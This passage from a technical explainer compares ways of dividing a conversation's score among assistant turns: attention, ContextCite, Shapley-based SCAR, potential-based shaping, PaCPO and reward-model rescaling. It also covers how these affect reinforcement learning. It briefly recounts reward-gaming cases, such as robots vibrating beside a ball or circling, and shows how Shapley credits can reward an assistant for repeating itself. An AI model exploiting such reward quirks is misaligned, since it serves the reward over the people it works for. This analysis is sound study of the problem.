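| ConFETTI, Tokengeist | Links | 70.3 | 65.8 |
| ConFETTI, Tokengeist | Original sources | 91.9 | 83.9 |
| TauBench, single measurement | Links | 18.8 | 17.1 |
| TauBench, Tokengeist | Links | 52.5 | 48.6 |
| TauBench, Tokengeist | Original sources | 86.9 | 78.2 |

Attention found more of the original sources with every model. It was also better at identifying the relevant words within a turn. Its lead on links was less consistent, and ContextCite did better with two of the four models on TauBench, a set of airline and shop conversations. Tracing a claim through a ConFETTI conversation took about 0.6 seconds with attention and 23 seconds with ContextCite.

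This test was difficult for ContextCite, which took only 64 measurements, each with a random set of sentences hidden. A typical ConFETTI conversation had 77 sentences, so 64 measurements were too few to determine every sentence's effect. More measurements might have closed the gap, but they would have required even more computation.

The benchmark also measures something different from turn credit. Language models recorded what each claim depends on, and people checked a sample of these records. Tang and colleagues say their results measure agreement with the records, not with the causes inside the model. A turn can be the source of a fact but have little effect on the conversation score, as when the assistant mentions the printer's colour. Attention may therefore be a good way to find turns worth testing, even if it is a poor way to divide the score among them.

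### SCAR's comparison with attention

Cao and colleagues tested attention and Shapley values against each other as training rewards. SCAR, short for Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards, divides a single response into units and calculates each unit's Shapley value. The units are tokens in very short responses, phrases in medium ones and sentences in long ones. For a coalition S, the value function is

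v(S) = the reward model's score for the response with blanks in place of the units outside S.

SCAR scores partial texts in which the remaining units keep their original order, and it uses Owen values to reduce the number of coalitions. Blanking out the other units creates incoherent counterfactuals, and using attention weights avoids this problem. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR assumes the reward model can score partial texts meaningfully.

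SCAR also sets v(no units) to zero instead of measuring it, so the credits add up to the whole score, not the rise in score. In the printer conversation, this would change the Shapley values from 1.33, 2.33 and 2.33 to 2, 3 and 3. The extra 2 points are the conversation's score with no assistant turns, split equally among the three turns. Shapley values can be negative, so SCAR avoids attention's problem with signs, but its credits still depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero.

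The experiments used the same three kinds of task as Chan and colleagues' study:

- GPT-2 small continued film reviews with 16 to 24 new tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored them.
- Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts in up to 53 tokens. The reward model agreed with people's choices between summaries about 74 per cent of the time.
- OpenLLaMA-7B answered requests in up to 256 tokens, and a reward model with 3 billion parameters scored how helpful the answers were.

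All the methods used PPO with the same settings, and each result averages five runs. The models trained with SCAR had the highest average reward on all three test sets. Using SCAR instead of a single final reward raised the average from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries, and from 6.93 to 7.31 for helpful answers.

The reward model provides both the credits and these test scores, so Cao and colleagues also asked LLM judges to compare about 1,000 pairs of responses for each of two tasks.

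| SCAR compared with | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | preferred in 60.3% | preferred in 54.9% |
| Single final reward | preferred in 61.2% | preferred in 56.3% |

With 1,000 comparisons, chance alone would move these figures by up to about 3 percentage points, so the preference for SCAR over attention is probably real on both tasks, though small for helpful answers.

The judges preferred SCAR to attention almost as often as they preferred it to a single final reward. This suggests that attention improved quality only a little, which is surprising given the 69.3 per cent preference Chan and colleagues found on a similar task. The results don't strictly conflict, because pairwise preferences don't have to be consistent with one another and the two studies used different judging set-ups. Still, the benefit of attention seems to depend on the details of training and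 evaluation.

SCAR's extra readings also take time. With tokens as units, 1,000 training steps on the summaries took 48 GPU hours, and the model gained less reward per hour than it did with attention. With phrases as units, the same number of steps took 7 GPU hours and the reward was similar, so the model gained more reward per hour with SCAR than with attention. These comparisons used one run of each method. They show that Shapley values can be worth the extra time when there are few units, which is encouraging for conversations with only a few turns.

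But Cao and colleagues compared the methods only within single responses. Blanking out a phrase leaves most sentences understandable, but blanking out a whole turn can make the conversation incoherent, so the advantage over attention might shrink. It might also grow, because useful and harmful turns can offset each other more in a conversation, and attention can't give them different signs.

A first test on conversations wouldn't need any training. A developer could calculate attention shares and leave-one-out credits with the same reward model and check whether both rank the turns in the same order. This takes no more runs of the model than leave-one-out alone, because the run on the full conversation also produces the attention weights. If the rankings agreed on a sample that included conversations with repeated or harmful turns, the developer could use attention for the remaining conversations.

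## Using turn credits as training rewards

Turn credits from any of these methods can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The developer still wants a higher conversation score, and extra rewards can lead training away from that aim. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two older failures of this kind. A soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A bicycle-riding robot rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles and never reached the goal.

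### SCAR's proof

Cao and colleagues present a proof that SCAR avoids this problem. If a response scores r, SCAR gives each unit of its text α times the unit's Shapley value when the unit ends, and gives the remaining (1 − α) × r at the end of the response. They set α to 1 for summaries and 0.8 for film reviews and helpful answers.

Their Theorem 3.1 concerns policies, which are rules for choosing what to write next. Any policy that is best under SCAR's rewards is also best under the original score, and vice versa. The proof has three steps:

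1. SCAR sets the value of an empty response to zero, so by efficiency the Shapley values add up to r.
2. The total reward is therefore αr + (1 − α)r = r, the same as without SCAR.
3. Every response keeps its total, so every policy keeps its average total, and the policy with the highest average stays the same.

Shuyuan Zhang, one of SCAR's authors, restates the theorem unchanged in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025).

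The same argument applies to conversation turns. Measuring v(no turns) instead of setting it to zero is harmless if its value depends only on the user's opening message, because every total for that message then falls by the same amount. If the experimenter removes the assistant's turns but keeps the user's later messages, v(no turns) depends on what the assistant wrote, and the totals no longer all fall by the same amount.

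These three steps are sound, but they compare complete policies by their total rewards. Training algorithms adjust one choice at a time, and most don't use the total to evaluate each choice.

### Does SCAR use a potential?

Cao and colleagues introduce their proof as a case of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. This method adds a reward of the form

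F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where the potential Φ gives a number to every state. In a conversation, the state is everything the user and the assistant have written so far. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, but in conversations it is usually 1.

When we add up these rewards with γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, as the intermediate scores do in forward differences, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start). For example, a cyclist who rides in a circle gains potential on one side and loses it on the other. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that potentials preserve the whole ranking of policies, not only the best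 one. This matters because training rarely reaches the best policy. For tasks that end, such as conversations, the potential at the end must not depend on what the agent did, so researchers usually set it to zero.

Cao and colleagues never name a potential for SCAR, and the printer conversation shows why they couldn't. Suppose that in turn 3 the assistant says a harmless goodbye instead of repeating the fix. The score is still 8, but the Shapley values change:

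| Turn 3 | Credit of question | Credit of fix | Credit of turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the fix | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 6 |
| Says goodbye | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

If these credits came from a potential, the potential would rise over the first two turns by the sum of those two turns' credits. That sum is 3.67 if a repeat follows and 6 if a goodbye follows. But the conversation up to that point is the same in both cases, so any function of the state would rise by the same amount in both, and the credits can't come from a potential.

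Forbes and colleagues extend the theory to potentials that depend on more than the current state. One of their methods adds extra rewards as they arise and subtracts their total at the last step. SCAR's rewards have this form, because the last unit's Shapley value is the score minus all the earlier credits. Forbes and colleagues prove that their method leaves the best policies unchanged, but only if no extra reward depends on later actions. Shapley credits violate this condition, since the fix's credit is 2.33 or 5 depending on turn 3.

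### When a later turn changes earlier credits

This condition matters because of how training judges each turn. It usually looks at the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that turn onward. Rewards from earlier turns are already settled in most tasks, so including them would only add noise. PPO, the algorithm behind SCAR's experiments, works this way. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the turn credits, then

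reward-to-go at turn t = total − (c₁ + … + c₍t−1₎).

Subtracting the earlier credits is harmless as long as the assistant's choice at turn t can't change them, but in the printer conversation the choice at turn 3 does change them. The reward-to-go at that turn is 2.33 for the repeat and 0 for the goodbye, so training makes the repeat more likely even though both conversations score 8. Choosing the repeat lowers the combined credit of the question and the fix from 6 to 3.67, and the repeat is credited with the 2.33-point difference.

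This is a calculation from the printer table, not an experimental finding. It shows that equal totals don't guarantee that each choice gets the right reward. Judging turn 3 by the total instead, which is 6 in both cases, would mean giving every turn in a conversation the same number, so the Shapley values would no longer affect training.

Shapley credits can even reward a choice that lowers the score. Suppose giving the fix twice annoys the user and lowers the score by 1 point whenever both copies are present. The conversation now scores 7 with the repeat and 8 with the goodbye, but the repeat still gets 1.83 points of credit and the goodbye still gets none. The repeat's credit would become negative only if the annoyance lowered the score by more than 4.67 points.

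With only two turns, the error has a simple formula. When turn b follows turn a, it adds v(a, b) − v(a). Its Shapley value is the average of this amount and what b would add alone, so it exceeds what b added by

½ × [v(a) + v(b) − v(a, b) − v(no turns)].

As rewards, Shapley values are too high for turns that repeat earlier work and too low for turns that complete it. If the printer conversation ends after the fix, for example, the fix raises the score from 2 to 8 but is credited with only 5 of those 6 points, because the question is credited with the other one.

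Other ways of dividing a finished conversation's score have related problems. If the score is shared equally and an insult in turn 3 lowers it from 8 to 5, that turn's reward falls by only 1 point, because the first two turns lose the other 2. Training still discourages the insult, but only a third as strongly as it should. Attention shares also depend on later turns, although Cao and colleagues say potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for attention redistribution too.

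Forbes and colleagues describe the same pattern in a 2015 method for turning any ordinary extra reward into a potential-based one. In 2022, other researchers showed that the method preserved the best choice for the first action in a run but not always for later ones. Shapley credits behave similarly because the reward-to-go at the first turn is the whole total, and earlier credits start to matter only from the second turn.

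Training on Shapley values can still work. SCAR achieved higher rewards than training with a single final reward, and a summary of 53 tokens leaves little room for repetition. Setting α to 0.8 also reduces the unearned reward by a fifth. The risk should be greater in long conversations, where an assistant has many chances to repeat earlier advice.

### Credits that depend only on the past

Forward differences avoid the problem because their potential is the score of the conversation so far, which the assistant's later turns can't change. In the printer conversation, the differences are 0, 6 and 0 whether turn 3 is a repeat or a goodbye, so the reward-to-go at turn 3 is zero either way.

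Using the reward-to-go also corrects the main weakness of forward differences, which give the clarifying question no credit. The reward-to-go at turn 1 is 0 + 6 + 0 = 6. If the assistant had skipped the question and gone straight to the fix, the score would have risen only from 2 to 6, for a reward-to-go of 4. Training therefore favours asking by 2 points, the amount the question adds to the score. If each turn were rewarded only for its own forward difference, training would not encourage the assistant to ask.

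The potential doesn't have to be accurate either. If a scorer misjudges the conversation after turn 2, the error raises one reward and lowers the next by the same amount, so the developer can use a rough scorer for unfinished conversations as long as the final score is right. A good potential mainly makes learning faster. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cites a proof that in simple settings, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its estimate of each state's value.

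*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) applies a potential of this kind to conversation. Each scenario has two versions, called worlds, which differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo may present only if Maya can't attend, and at first only Maya knows whether she can. After the conversation, each agent separately records the plan they agreed on. A program checks whether the two records match and the plan works, and an LLM judge checks whether the conversation supports the plan. The final reward is 0.8 for passing the program's check plus 0.2 for passing the judge's.

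Their training method, PaCPO, runs the same agent in both worlds. After each turn it asks the agent, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the conversation stopped there. PaCPO then calculates

Φ = 0.25 × (1 if the plan works in its own world, otherwise 0) + 0.10 × d.

The paired credit d is 1 if this plan works in its own world but the other world's plan doesn't, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if both work or both fail. It stays at 0 until the agent has access to the deciding fact in both conversations. Leo would record the same plan in both worlds until he learns whether Maya can attend, after which a good plan should differ between them.

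PaCPO sets the potential to zero at the start and the end, and adds the change in potential to each turn's reward. In the paper's example, the potential is 0.25 after the first turn and 0.35 after the second, so the original rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. They still sum to 1, as with SCAR, but here the agent's last turn cannot change the 0.35 it has already earned.

Kang and colleagues used each method to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 384 conversations and tested it on 240 tasks. They counted a task as a success only if it passed both checks.

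| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4% |
| PPO with the whole reward at the end | 25.0% |
| PaCPO without waiting for the deciding fact | 25.8% |
| PaCPO with credits moved to random turns | 26.3% |
| PaCPO comparing two plans from the same world | 26.3% |
| PaCPO | 28.3% |

PaCPO succeeded in 68 tasks, PPO in 60, and a version of PaCPO with the credits moved to other turns in 63. Moving the credits therefore removed more than half of PaCPO's lead over PPO, which suggests that their position matters, but each result comes from one training run and differences this small could be chance. When each trained agent talked to a copy of itself, PaCPO's lead over PPO averaged only 1.1 points over three repeats.

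The source of PaCPO's lead also raises doubts. Half of its eight extra successes came from scenarios about agreeing on a quantity, where both methods produced workable plans equally often (75 per cent). PaCPO did better there because its plans were more often supported by the conversation, and its potential doesn't measure that support. The study is therefore a good example of how to redistribute a reward without changing its total, but only weak evidence that doing so improves the assistant.

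### Rescaling and gating

Researchers often adjust credits before training on them, which can undo the equality of totals. In Feng and colleagues' example about Mia's video game, the Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 add up to 3. SAVOIR then applies

rescaled credit = 10 × (credit − lowest credit) / (highest credit − lowest credit),

which turns them into 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. Mia's last turn raised the expected score by 0.3 but now gets nothing, and the total is 15.

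Rescaling also hides whether the conversation went well. Credits of −0.6, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.7 would mean the assistant lowered its expected score by 1 point. But the gaps between them are the same as in Mia's conversation, so they also become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. Credits a tenth the size of Mia's would give the same result. The rescaled numbers show only how a turn compares with the others in its own conversation. A simple alternative is to divide every credit in the training set by the same constant, which keeps the signs and the differences between conversations.

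LOTAPO changes its credits even more but keeps the outcome reward beside them. For every word in a search turn, Zhu and colleagues use

training signal = outcome advantage + λ × gated credit,

where the outcome advantage comes from the final answer, as in GRPO. The words of the final answer get only the outcome advantage. The gate, which sets some search credits to zero, never removes it.

The gate changes the balance of the extra rewards. Before gating, the rescaled credits for one question average zero. If every search helped, the gate removes the negative rescaled credits of the below-average searches. Only positive credits remain, so training encourages searching overall. If every search did harm, only negative credits remain. This seems sensible, but the extra rewards are no longer just a different division of the final reward.

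Whether the final answer still dominates depends on λ. With λ = 1, training would make a search with a credit of 1.5 more likely even in a bad run with an outcome advantage of −1. That may be right if the search found good evidence that the agent then misread, but a misleading credit would have the same effect. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one safeguard, a method called PIES that gradually shrinks the extra rewards to zero by the end of training, so they help early learning without changing the final aim.

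### Training a reward model on hindsight

SAVOIR and Sotopia-RL train the assistant on a reward model's predictions of the credits rather than the credits themselves. The credits depend on what happens after a reply, which isn't part of the reward model's input. Because that model is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction is the average credit that such a reply received in the recorded conversations.

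This removes the difficulty with reward-to-go, because a later turn can no longer change an earlier reward. But the totals no longer match. Suppose the assistant repeated the fix in half of the recorded printer conversations and said goodbye in the other half. The model is trained on the unscaled Shapley values and predicts them perfectly on average:

| Turn 3 | Reward for question | Reward for fix | Reward for turn 3 | Total |
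|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the fix | 1.17 | 3.67 | 2.33 | 7.17 |
| Says goodbye | 1.17 | 3.67 | 0 | 4.83 |

The totals still average 6, but repeating the fix now earns 2.33 points more than saying goodbye. Judging each turn by the total would have removed the preference for repetition with the original Shapley values, but it doesn't with the reward model, because the preference is now part of the total.

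The predictions also go out of date. As the assistant learns to repeat itself, the average Shapley value of the original fix falls from 3.67 towards 2.33, but the reward model keeps predicting 3.67 until someone recalculates the credits and retrains it. The effect may be smaller in SAVOIR, where neither copy gets much credit if the assistant would give the fix anyway.

Hindsight still seems to help, since Sotopia-RL's score drops without it. A reward model trained on credits assigned in hindsight can learn to recognise replies that usually help later in the conversation.

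A developer could keep this advantage by training the model to predict the final conversation score instead of the turn credits. Each turn's reward would be the change in the prediction, much as in RUDDER, with the real score replacing the last prediction. The final scores in the training data would still provide hindsight, but the predictions would form a potential. In the printer conversation, a well-trained model would already predict 8 after the fix, so the repeat and the goodbye would get no reward.
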